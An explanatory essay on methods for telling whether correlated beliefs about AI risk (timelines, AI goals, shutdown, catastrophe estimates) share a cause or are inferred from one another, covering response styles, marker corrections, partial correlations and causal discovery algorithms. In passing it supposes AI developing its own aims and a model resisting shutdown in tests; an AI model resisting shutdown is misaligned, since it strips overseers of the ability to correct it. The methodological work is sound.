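# How to tell whether AI risk beliefs share a cause or are inferred from one another

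## Why AI risk beliefs go together: five explanations

Beliefs about AI risk tend to go together. Someone who expects AI to overtake human scientists within a few years is also more likely to think that people will fail to control it and to give disaster a high probability. A single temperament or habit of thought may shape all of a person's answers, or people may infer some answers from others. Both explanations fit much the same survey results. The methods for telling them apart come largely from statistics and political psychology, where the same question about liberal and conservative opinions is more than sixty years old.

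In debates about AI risk, a crux is a belief on which a person's whole view of the risk depends, according to that person or an observer. Three come up often: that advanced AI will arrive soon ("short timelines"), that it will have goals of its own, and that its operators will be unable to switch it off when it misbehaves. The view said to depend on them is the catastrophe estimate, often called P(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates vary widely. In a 2023 exercise, a worried group of specialists gave a median of 20% by 2100, and a sceptical group, most of them experienced forecasters, gave 0.12%.

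Ines and Tom are two hypothetical respondents. Ines expects AI that outperforms the best human scientists by 2030, believes it will develop aims that nobody gave it, doubts that anyone could shut it down, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%. Tom doesn't expect such AI before 2090, thinks AI is software that does what its users set it to do, believes people could shut it down, and puts the chance at 0.5%. These beliefs don't have to go together. Three yes-or-no questions about timing, aims and shutdown allow eight combinations of answers, and a third person could consistently expect powerful AI by 2030, think of it as a tool that people can shut down, and put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The beliefs co-vary if Ines's and Tom's combinations turn up more often than they would if the answers were independent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*,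 found two clusters roughly like theirs among 111 AI experts.

### Five ways to produce the same pattern

Ines may simply be someone who expects new things to go badly, or who gives long theoretical arguments more credit than most people do. A shared disposition of this kind is a lasting trait or habit of thought that influences several beliefs at once:

disposition → each crux; disposition → catastrophe estimate

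In this explanation, AI risk beliefs go together because they share a cause, and none of them influences the others. Personality could be one such cause. The preprint *P(doom) versus AI optimism* links agreeableness, low neuroticism and ease with technology to how Americans see AI.

It is also possible that Ines reasoned her way to 40%. Belief-to-belief inference means holding or changing one belief because of another, and its forward form runs from the cruxes to the conclusion:

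crux → catastrophe estimate

People may infer one AI risk belief from another. If AI comes soon, there is little time to prepare, so disaster is more likely. Inference can also link one crux to another. A system with a goal of its own has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Believing that AI will have such goals is therefore a reason to doubt that an off switch would work. The INSEAD working paper *Why They Disagree* fits this explanation. It sorts the arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. However, a transcript shows how people defend a view in public, and they may have reached it in another way.

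Turn the arrow round and the result is backward inference, in which people adjust their beliefs about the premises to fit a conclusion they already hold:

catastrophe estimate → crux

Tom may have started out convinced that talk of extinction is absurd, and then favored long timelines because they remove one reason to take it seriously. This can be reasonable, since someone with good independent grounds for rejecting a conclusion can justifiably doubt the premises that lead to it. It becomes a problem when someone without such grounds adjusts the premises anyway.

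Neither of them need have done any reasoning at all. In package adoption, people take over a set of beliefs together from a group or a source, without deriving one from another:

group or source → each crux; group or source → catastrophe estimate

The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that very few people ever put together a wide-ranging belief system, and that everyone else receives it in "packages" that feel like natural wholes. He distinguished knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why. Someone can learn that people who worry about AI also expect it soon, and adopt both opinions, without knowing how one bears on the other. The packages can seem inevitable and still change. In the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed to belong with the small-town Republican right, but Converse pointed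 out that some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, and that its supporters had justified that alliance equally well.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast their view that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, with the expectation of imminent superintelligence. They write that the parts of each worldview "reinforce each other and form a tight bundle", and that anyone who mixes the two risks contradiction. But they also say that their case about the economy (institutions adapt slowly) and their case about safety (control is achievable without solving alignment) overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. Readers who accept both therefore probably didn't infer one from the other. They may have found each case convincing separately, or they may have adopted both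 because they read them in the same essay.

The last possibility is that the pattern lies in the answers and hardly at all in the beliefs. This is an artefact of measurement:

way of answering → answer about a crux; way of answering → stated catastrophe estimate

A respondent who tends to tick "agree", or who favours the ends of every scale, will give correlated answers to unrelated questions. Wording also affects answers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* cites a large survey of AI researchers in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on how the question was worded.

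### A dispute about doom in general

*Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger 2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, applies to AI a question raised by a survey of climate experts. Experts who expected severe damage, and who had little faith in current efforts to prevent it, were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) than their less pessimistic colleagues. This looked backwards to Heninger. He guessed that the experts had first decided how bad things were and then answered every question from that overall sense of doom, and he wondered whether people in AI alignment did the same. He listed nine questions, including how soon AI will arrive, how fragile good values are and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. He granted that some pairs of answers should correlate, but thought correlation across all nine would be suspicious.

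Heninger's proposal could fit two of the explanations, because he left open where the overall sense of doom comes from. It might be general pessimism, which would make it a shared disposition. Or it might be a conclusion that someone reached by thinking about one question and then applied to the rest, which is closer to backward inference.

Readers who discussed *Against a General Factor of Doom* on the forum LessWrong objected that good reasoning would produce much of the correlation. Short timelines and a fast takeoff (a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) both leave less time to prepare and to correct mistakes, so both should raise the catastrophe estimate. One reader was surprised that people's views did not correlate more. But people disagree about how much correlation good reasoning would produce, and even about its direction, so it is hard to call any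 observed correlation excessive. For example, Heninger read the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as thinking that short timelines go with a slow takeoff. A reader replied that gradual progress does speed up research, but that a stronger effect links a slow takeoff to long timelines, because if advanced AI is hard to build, it will come both later and more gradually.

Another reader's reply complicates the choice between disposition and inference. Someone who believes, roughly, that current research will lead to advanced AI by default and with little warning could reach gloomy answers about timelines, takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. That belief would be a common source of the others, as a temperament would be, but people would infer the others from it. The reader doubted that it could explain every gloomy view, such as the view that institutions cannot coordinate at all.

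Heninger informally compared only a few pairs of questions in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers did not look correlated to him. He thought this could mean either that the respondents had thought in detail about the questions or that they had no model of the subject at all. Most of these researchers do not work on AI safety, so the comparison does not show whether beliefs are correlated among people who do.

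### What a correlation can and cannot show

Correlation measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation. A common cause is a third thing that influences both quantities, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Converse called this the classic case of a spurious correlation.

A small invented example shows why the correlation alone leaves the cause open. A hundred people say whether advanced AI will come soon and whether the off switch will fail:

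| | Switch will fail | Switch will work |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes soon | 34 | 16 |
| AI comes late | 16 | 34 |

Of those who expect AI soon, 68% doubt the switch; of the rest, 32% do. The correlation is 0.36.

Suppose that fifty of these people are gloomy by temperament and fifty are cheerful. Each gloomy person has an 80% chance of saying "soon" and, independently, an 80% chance of saying "fail". For each cheerful person, both chances are 20%. The gloomy half contributes 32 people who say both "soon" and "fail", and the cheerful half contributes 2, which gives the 34 in the table. The other cells also match the table, even though neither belief has influenced the other.

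The same table could arise without any difference in temperament. It would if fifty people came to expect AI soon and 68% of them concluded that nobody will have time to build a reliable switch, while 32% of the other fifty doubted the switch for other reasons. It would also arise if people started with the switch and reasoned towards the timeline, or if a gloomy newsletter or a habit of ticking "yes" took the place of the gloomy temperament. A bigger sample would make the figure of 0.36 more precise, but we still couldn't tell from it which explanation is right.

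Something does differ between these histories, but seeing it takes more information than the table holds. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once a third is known, neither helps to predict the other. In symbols, for beliefs A and B and a third variable D:

P(A and B | D) = P(A | D) × P(B | D)

In the temperament story, the share of gloomy people who hold both beliefs is exactly the product of the shares who hold each one, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 32 people in 50. Anyone who knows that Ines is gloomy therefore learns nothing about her view of the switch from her timeline. Among all hundred people, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true share is 0.34. To use this, a researcher has to know who is gloomy.

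The other difference appears when a belief changes. Converse distinguished two kinds of constraint. Static constraint is how well one of a person's beliefs predicts the others at one moment. In the invented example, it is the gap between 68% and 32%. Dynamic constraint is how much a change in one belief changes related beliefs. Suppose new evidence convinces all fifty of the "soon" people that AI is a long way off. If they had inferred from the short timeline that the switch would fail, and they revise that conclusion as readily as they reached it, the number who doubt the switch falls from 50 to 32. If temperament produced both answers, the number stays at 50, even though static constraint was the same in both cases before the evidence arrived.

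### Changing one belief from outside

Coppock and Green (2022) say in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* that such a change must be real rather than a fluke of sampling, be large enough for its consequences to be detectable, and directly affect only one belief. News events rarely meet the last condition. Suppose a laboratory releases a model that is far more capable than the previous one and also resists shutdown in tests. This gives people a reason to shorten their timelines and a separate reason to doubt that an off switch would work, so the two beliefs will change together even in someone who never infers one from the other.

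Where the conditions do hold, the explanations lead to these expectations:

| Explanation | Catastrophe estimate | Other cruxes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition | Stays where it was | Stay where they were |
| Forward inference | Moves with the changed crux | Move only if the person reasons from the changed crux to them |
| Backward inference | Stays; the changed crux may slip back | May shift to keep the conclusion supported |
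| Package adoption | Stays, unless the person loses faith in the group or source | The same |
| Artefact of measurement | Stays | Stay; different question formats weaken the original correlation |

Forward inference is the only explanation that leads us to expect a person's estimate to change when their view on the crux changes. If the estimate stays the same, the other explanations in the table all remain possible. That result doesn't completely rule out forward inference either, because the person may give that crux little weight, or their view on it may have changed too little to affect the estimate.

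Coppock and Green raise the possibility that different causal models hold for different people, in which case an average over a sample could describe almost nobody in it. The cause of a belief can also change over one person's life. Ines might have worked through the arguments premise by premise ten years ago to reach her 40% estimate, but now repeat it out of habit without returning to the premises. An experiment that shifted her timeline today might then leave the estimate unchanged, even though she originally inferred it.

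The answer matters for a good deal of practical work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe several attempts to identify the cruxes between their camp and those who believe superintelligence is imminent, and to agree on indicators that might help to decide between the two views. This work is worthwhile if people infer their catastrophe estimates from such cruxes, because convincing evidence that operators can always shut an AI down should then bring Ines's estimate much closer to Tom's. But if a disposition produces both her estimate and her views on the cruxes, she may accept that operators can always shut an AI down and still say 38%.

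The answer also affects how much weight an outsider should give to Ines being worried on every count. Her three judgements might each be worth something if she examined the cruxes separately, but together they count for little more than one if her temperament produced them all. The same is true of Tom's reassurances. Either of them could still be right about the future.

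## Correlations produced by the way people answer

Suppose Ines and Tom both think something is unlikely, but Ines writes 20% where Tom writes 2%. On a questionnaire with ten such questions, her answers will all be higher than his, whatever the questions are about. Psychologists call a habit like this a response style. Response styles are one source of common method variance, which is correlation that comes from the way researchers measure beliefs. Until someone has estimated its size, correlated answers about AI risk are weak evidence that the beliefs come from a shared disposition or are inferred from one another.

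### Habits that link unrelated answers

Some people habitually tick "agree" on questionnaires, a response style known as acquiescence. If the statements include "Advanced AI will arrive before 2035" and "Nobody will be able to switch it off", these people look worried on both counts. If the second statement is instead "Operators will always be able to switch it off", the same people seem to combine short timelines with confidence in control. Acquiescence can therefore create a cluster of beliefs or hide a real one, depending on how the statements are worded.

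Extreme responding, a preference for the ends of a scale, produces a correlation only when most respondents lean the same way. If nearly everyone doubts both statements, extreme responders tick "strongly disagree" for both and the rest tick "somewhat disagree" for both. If opinion on each question is evenly split and the beliefs are unrelated, extreme responders are as likely to choose opposite ends as the same end, so no correlation appears.

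People also attach very different numbers to the same feeling. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said that she had to be an optimist and settled on about 15%, a number others would give to express alarm.

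Some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Even a few of them can create a large correlation between two questions if everyone else gives low numbers. If 95 out of 100 people give unrelated answers to the two questions, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points on each, and the other five write 50% for both, the correlation across all 100 is 0.44, entirely because of those five. Correlating the ranks of the answers instead of the percentages reduces it to about 0.14.

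It is hard to tell afterwards whether people chose a middle answer because they believed the odds were about even or because they couldn't say. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard who chose among ranges of probability for AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The ranges may explain little of the gap, because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years had passed. But the answers don't show which people in the middle range couldn't give an estimate.

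The order of the questions can also affect the correlation. Someone who has just predicted superhuman AI by 2030 still has that prediction in mind when they reach the catastrophe question, and may want the two answers to look consistent. They may also work out for the first time that an early arrival makes disaster more likely. The questionnaire has then prompted a real inference, but the correlation is still weak evidence of what they believed before taking it.

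### From a habit to a correlation

The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Treat each answer as a mixture of a habit H and everything else, and scale all the quantities so that their variance is 1. If the habit accounts for a share s of the variance of both answers, then:

answer A = √s × H + √(1 − s) × A*

answer B = √s × H + √(1 − s) × B*

Here A* and B* are the parts of the answers that have nothing to do with the habit. If the correlation between those parts is ρ, the correlation between the answers themselves is:

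r = s + (1 − s) × ρ

When the beliefs are unrelated, ρ is zero and r equals s. A habit of giving high numbers that accounts for 20% of the variance of every answer therefore makes unrelated beliefs correlate at 0.20. For such a habit to produce a correlation of 0.36 on its own, like the one between timelines and the off switch in the earlier invented example, it would have to account for 36% of the variance of both answers. If it accounted for 20%, the correlation between the remaining parts would be (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80, which is also 0.20. (Random slips work the other way and weaken correlations.)

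A response habit can produce a correlation even if it affects two answers unequally. If it accounts for 40% of the variance in one answer and 10% in the other, answers about unrelated beliefs will still correlate at √(0.40 × 0.10) = 0.20.

### Remedies before and after the survey

*Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) reviews the sources of these biases and evaluates two kinds of remedy. Procedural remedies change how researchers collect the answers, and statistical remedies correct the results afterwards.

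Questionnaires can counter acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, by including reverse-worded items. Suppose this habit accounts for 20% of the variance of each answer, and that expecting AI soon truly correlates at 0.30 with doubting that the off switch will work. If the statement about the switch is "The switch will fail", the observed correlation is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44. If it is "The switch will work", only the part due to belief changes sign, so the correlation is 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04. Half the sum of the two correlations gives the contribution of the habit, 0.20, and half the difference gives the contribution of belief, 0.24.

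Some respondents misread reversed statements, for example by overlooking a "not". A statement and its reversed version may also not be exact opposites, since someone can believe that operators will be able to switch off most AI systems and still expect one to escape. For probability questions, researchers can ask half the sample for the chance of a catastrophe and the other half for the chance of avoiding one. If they ask everyone both questions, many respondents will notice the connection and make their two answers add up to 100%.

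Researchers can also ask about timelines in March and about catastrophe in April. By then most people have forgotten their exact answers, so question order and the wish to look consistent have less influence. The delay doesn't remove a lasting habit of writing high numbers, though, and some respondents drop out or change their minds before April.

Mixing answer formats works better against habits in how people use numbers. If a researcher asks for a probability of catastrophe and a year for the arrival of advanced AI, a tendency to give high percentages cannot raise both answers. However, people find some formats harder than others, and the extra noise can make a real correlation look weaker.

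One statistical remedy is to assume that an unobserved variable, called a method factor, influences every answer, and then to remove its effect. But this factor can capture more than response style. If a respondent gives gloomy answers throughout because she is gloomy, the factor includes her gloom along with any response style, and removing it also removes the shared disposition that the study was looking for.

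The marker-variable correction needs an extra question, the marker, on a subject that has nothing to do with the beliefs under study. Any correlation m between the marker and the other answers should then come from the method alone. Putting m in place of s in the formula above and solving for ρ gives:

adjusted r = (r − m) / (1 − m)

If timelines and catastrophe estimates correlate at 0.45, and each correlates at 0.15 with the marker, the adjusted correlation is 0.30 / 0.85, or 0.35, which is about a fifth lower than the original.

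The correction works only if the habit influences the marker as strongly as it influences the other answers. Suppose the habit accounts for 40% of the variance in the AI answers but only 10% of the variance in the marker, perhaps because the marker is a question about office furniture with five boxes to tick. The marker then correlates at 0.20 with the AI answers, while the habit adds 0.40 to the correlation between the AI answers themselves. The researcher therefore subtracts too little and reports a link that may not exist.

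Researchers disagree about whether this is a serious problem. *Common Method Variance in IS Research* examined a survey of 227 people in information systems. It found method variance, but concluded that the biases were "not substantial" and that the marker technique detected them about as well as older tools. One survey in one field can't settle the matter for AI risk, where people have no track record to check their estimates against and their answering habits can affect the results more. Even supporters of markers have been cautious. In Social Science Space's *Marcia Simmering on the Detection of Common Method Variance* (2015), Simmering said that her earlier research had found markers "potentially useful", and that repeated questions about that work led to a further study of how researchers choose and report markers.

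### Asteroids as a marker, and the trouble with pessimism

For forecasts of AI catastrophe, a natural marker is a forecast of a disaster unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid impact that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. It calls for the same kind of answer, and respondents have about as little idea what number to give. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would be worse choices, because people may infer these risks from AI risk or the reverse. Karger mentions the worry that AI could make biological attacks easier, and that a great-power war could speed up investment in AI.

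Even a question about asteroid risk can pick up real beliefs that also affect answers about AI. According to Karger, beliefs about different risks were correlated in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, and he suggested that people might differ in how fragile they think the world is. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will sincerely give higher odds of disaster from both asteroids and AI. Suppose the asteroid question correlates at 0.30 with both AI answers, half because of number habits and half because of real pessimism. The marker correction then cuts the correlation between the AI answers from 0.45 to 0.21, whereas correcting for habits alone would have left 0.35. The researcher would mistake the difference, which is evidence for a shared disposition, for an artefact.

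A second marker about something pleasant could help separate pessimism from a habit of writing high numbers. One example is the chance that archaeologists find an intact royal tomb in Egypt within ten years. People who tend to write high numbers will give high odds of both the asteroid and the tomb, while pessimists will give high odds of the asteroid and low odds of the tomb. If the AI answers correlate at 0.30 with the asteroid and at zero with the tomb, half the sum of the correlations (0.15) is the part due to number habits, and half the difference (also 0.15) is the part due to pessimism. This works only if pessimism affects the two markers equally strongly, in opposite directions. Many people who fear for civilisation are not pessimistic about archaeology, and the calculation would count some of their pessimism as a number habit.

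### How much a format can move an estimate

The institute's surveys of the American public show that some people's estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Karger's team first asked several hundred people recruited through the online platform Prolific to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The typical answers were 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The team then went back to the same people, showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, and the median for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

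Since the examples and the answer format changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In a follow-up, the team removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might only want to say that the risk was very low. If they only meant that it was very low, 2% and 1 in 30 million expressed the same belief.

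Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, doubts that the result undermines her figures. She writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that, to her knowledge, it has been seen only once, and that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and rounds it to a whole percentage would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. These are good reasons to believe that the typical researcher really sees a risk of several per cent. But researchers may still differ in how they turn a vague worry into a number, and such differences are enough to produce a correlation.

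A format affects the correlation between the logarithms of people's estimates when some people follow its examples down to one in millions and others stay at 2%. If it lowered everyone's estimate in the same proportion, that correlation would stay the same.

Sometimes a percentage in a survey is a forecast of how other experts will answer, not the probability of an event. The comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* record a correction to one of the institute's reports, which had confused the two. The experts had predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would choose a scenario of rapid progress as the best match for the state of AI in 2030, and the report had presented this as the chance of that scenario. An analyst who correlated such answers with catastrophe estimates would be mixing people's views about AI with their views about other experts.

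### How wording moves timelines

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016, and its results contain some of the largest wording effects in AI forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is odd. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, the survey team says it can't account for the gap, and that it would seem to be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event. Some respondents may have thought the questions refer to different events, for instance because they expect people to keep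 machines out of certain jobs.

The form of the answer mattered as well. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers before any statistical processing:

| Machines outperform people at | Years until the chance reaches 50% | Chance within a given period |
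|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

In the first row, the two groups of researchers considered the same event over the same 20 years, but one group's median was 50% and the other's was 30%. The effect isn't limited to remote possibilities. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent who had to state a probability gave 50% by 2043, but about 85% of those who had to name the year when the probability would reach 50% chose one before 2043.

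The newest edition, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, has a similar gap. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report by Portfolio on the results from 1,580 researchers, gives 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap had shrunk to 56 years, but the authors still could not fully explain it.

Answers to the catastrophe question depended far less on its wording. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. These asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI in general, from human inability to control AI, or from AI within the next hundred years. In 2023, every version had a median of 5% or 10%. In the 2024 edition, the general version had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, and the mean across all three versions was 18.2%.

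These results matter for the AI risk cluster because AI Impacts uses one format for all of a respondent's timing questions, to avoid confusing people. In the combined sample, researchers who give late dates for one milestone tend to give late dates for others, partly because half of them had the format that produces late dates. Calculating the correlations separately for each half removes this effect.

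Comparing the halves would also test whether a habit of giving high percentages explains the link between timelines and catastrophe estimates. Among researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years, this habit would raise both the chance of early AI and the catastrophe estimate, so shorter timelines would go with higher estimates. The habit could not create that correlation among researchers who named years instead. Adamczewski published the 2023 answers with his code, so anyone can compare the two correlations. If they are about equal, the habit is an unlikely source of the link. Pessimism would remain a possible source, since a pessimist may expect dangerous AI early in either format.

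## What conditional independence tests can and cannot show

In the invented example of a hundred people, half of them gloomy, a researcher who knew each person's temperament could check whether it explained the link between beliefs about timelines and the off switch. Most surveys about AI don't record temperament, but a researcher can still test whether one belief in the survey explains the link between two others. If one does, people may be reasoning from one of the linked beliefs to the other through it. If none does, the common source may be something the survey left out.

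### Two clean cases

The main tool is the partial correlation, which measures how far two variables still rise and fall together after allowing for a third. For beliefs A and C, allowing for B, the formula is:

r(AC given B) = (rAC − rAB × rBC) / √[(1 − rAB²) × (1 − rBC²)]

The numerator is the correlation between A and C minus the part that B accounts for. The denominator rescales the result, because A and C vary less among people who agree about B. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a partial correlation of zero means that A and C are conditionally independent given B.

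Suppose people reason in a chain. They expect AI soon (A), conclude that nobody will have time to build a reliable off switch (B), and therefore give a high catastrophe estimate (C). If each link has a correlation of 0.6, A and C correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The numerator of the partial correlation between A and C, controlling for B, is then 0.36 − 0.36, so the partial correlation is zero. Among people who doubt the switch equally, those with short timelines give no higher estimates than the rest.

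Now suppose that a gloomy temperament produces all three answers, and that each answer correlates with it at 0.7 (the answer's loading). Any two answers then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The partial correlation is (0.49 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or 0.33. It stays well above zero because people who doubt the switch equally still differ in how gloomy they are.

Survey results that matched these figures exactly would be easy to interpret, but Field's published diagram of beliefs can't be interpreted this way. It connects beliefs by their pairwise correlations, so a chain of three beliefs with correlations of 0.6 between neighbors would appear as a triangle.

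### Noise makes inference look like a common cause

The partial correlation in the chain is zero only if the survey measures B perfectly. The reliability of a question is the share of the variance in its answers that reflects what people believe. The rest is random variation from slips, passing moods and careless reading. If all three questions have a reliability of 0.7, every correlation shrinks to 0.7 of its true size, so the chain's correlations become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.25. The partial correlation is then (0.252 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.176), or about 0.09. Everyone in the sample still reasons from A to B to C, but A and C remain correlated after controlling for B, as they would if the beliefs shared a cause.

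The result depends on which variables are noisy. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, derive it for the case where only the middle variable is noisy. With links of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.7 for B alone, their formula gives a partial correlation of 0.14 between A and C. As B gets noisier, this rises towards 0.36, the full correlation between A and C, because controlling for a purely random answer removes none of it.

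Noise can reverse the apparent direction of influence. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which exercise burns calories and burning calories reduces weight. If calories are measured badly, the researcher may wrongly infer that losing weight causes people to burn calories. In the paper's numerical model of such a chain, this happens with 100 observations once noise makes up more than about 30% of the middle variable's variance. A survey question with a reliability just under 0.7 has that much noise.

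Blom and colleagues also prove that controlling for a noisy variable can reveal a true conditional independence only when separate effects happen to cancel. They therefore propose a test that can return "dependent", "independent" or "unknown".

A researcher who knows the reliabilities can correct for measurement error. Dividing the chain's correlations by 0.7 restores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36, and the partial correlation returns to zero. But a researcher who wrongly assumed a reliability of 0.6 would overcorrect and get a partial correlation of −0.14.

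### Why three beliefs are too few

Three questions can't distinguish the chain from the common cause without outside knowledge of the measurement noise. A single factor with loadings of 0.50, 0.84 and 0.50 exactly reproduces the noisy chain's correlations of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.25. A chain can also reproduce the correlations in the second case, where temperament made all three 0.49, if its links are 0.7 and the survey measures A and C perfectly and B with a reliability of 0.49.

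*The trouble with triples* explains why with a model of three noisy variables. The model has six unknowns, but the data provide only three correlations. The unknowns are the three correlations among the true values and how closely each of the three measurements follows its true value.

A fourth belief helps. Four beliefs have six correlations, which form three products that each use every belief once:

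r12 × r34,  r13 × r24,  r14 × r23

If one factor lies behind all four answers, each of these products equals the product of the four loadings, so all three are equal. Statisticians call this a vanishing tetrad because the differences between the products are zero. In a chain, the product that pairs neighbours is larger than the other two.

| Source of the correlations | r12 × r34 | r13 × r24 | r14 × r23 |
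|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, loadings of 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chain of four, links of 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| The same chain, reliability of 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Random error shrinks the chain's three products but leaves the contrast intact. Each product contains every belief exactly once, so noise in any answer shrinks all three in the same proportion, even if some questions are much noisier than others.

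Equal products point to a single source but don't identify it. Blom and colleagues use a theorem showing that, under the usual assumptions of linear effects and normal distributions, equal products mean a single variable separates all four answers. That variable could be a temperament, membership of a group, a habit of writing high numbers, or a belief from which people infer the rest. It could also be the catastrophe estimate itself, if people adjust each crux to fit it. Unequal products are more informative, since they count against any explanation in which a single source accounts for all the correlations among the answers.

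To check whether the source is one of the measured beliefs, we can test whether controlling for one of them makes the others independent. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) includes such a check in its tetrad method, which accepts a set of items only if no partial correlation within it is zero. Noise undermines this check too, because a partial correlation that should be zero can come out at about 0.09. The loadings are a better clue if the reliabilities are known. In the noisy chain of three, the factor's loading on B was 0.84, and the square of 0.84 is about 0.7, the same as B's reliability. The factor therefore accounts for everything in B except the noise. This suggests that the factor is B itself, since a temperament would normally leave part of each belief unexplained.

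### The PC algorithm

With ten beliefs there are 45 pairs and a great many possible partial correlations. Causal discovery algorithms organise the tests and turn the results into a diagram. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* describes its steps:

1. Join every belief to every other by a line.
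2. Remove the line between any two beliefs that are uncorrelated. Then remove it between any two that are independent after allowing for one neighbouring belief, then for two, and so on.
3. Look for colliders, where two beliefs both influence a third (A → B ← C). If A and C each have a line to B but none to each other, and they became independent without allowing for B, draw both arrows into B.
4. Give directions to the remaining lines wherever the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

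The original PC algorithm removed each line as soon as a test allowed it, so the result could depend on the order of the tests. A later version, PC-stable, waits until the end of each round to remove lines.

In the clean chain, PC removes the line between A and C because they are independent given B. It leaves the other two lines without arrows. The chain A → B → C, its reverse C → B → A and the fork A ← B → C all imply that rAC equals rAB × rBC, so no conditional independence test can tell them apart. Such models are called Markov equivalent.

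This is a serious limit for studying AI risk beliefs. A partial correlation of exactly zero is equally consistent with people reasoning from timelines to the switch to catastrophe, reasoning from catastrophe back to the switch and then to timelines, or forming a view of the switch and inferring both other beliefs from it.

A collider, by contrast, produces a distinctive pattern. Suppose timelines and doubts about the switch are unrelated, and each correlates at 0.5 with the catastrophe estimate because people infer the estimate from both. After controlling for the estimate, the correlation between the two cruxes is −0.33. Among people who all say 20%, those with long timelines must have reached that figure mainly because they doubt the switch. This pattern would be good evidence of forward inference, but it requires cruxes that are unrelated to begin with, and the AI risk cluster is of interest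 because its cruxes correlate.

Some methods use the shape of the data to find directions that PC can't. If Y depends on X plus independent noise, and the data are not normal, the leftover noise is independent of the predictor when the researcher predicts Y from X, but not when they predict X from Y. Catastrophe estimates are far from normal, as these methods require, but Zhang and colleagues show that measurement error also breaks this asymmetry. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) presents a method meant to recover the structure among the true values. Ni, Chen and Wang propose a separate method for questionnaires with ordered answer boxes in *Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires* (2025), and note that earlier methods often left the direction of influence undetermined.

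A bigger problem with PC is that it assumes there are no hidden common causes, so an analyst who uses it has ruled out an unmeasured shared disposition before looking at the data. If temperament produces all three answers, no partial correlation is zero, and PC keeps a link between every pair, wrongly implying that the beliefs influence one another directly. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) similarly warns that, with personality questionnaires, standard methods for observed variables can miss the traits behind the answers.

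### Allowing for hidden causes

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops that assumption. Like PC, it begins by removing lines between beliefs that turn out to be independent, but it uses different rules for the arrows. As *An individualized causal framework for learning intercellular communication networks* explains, FCI returns one diagram representing all the causal models that agree with the tests. A circle at the end of a line means that some of those models have an arrowhead there and others don't. A double-headed arrow means that a hidden cause influences both beliefs and neither causes the other.

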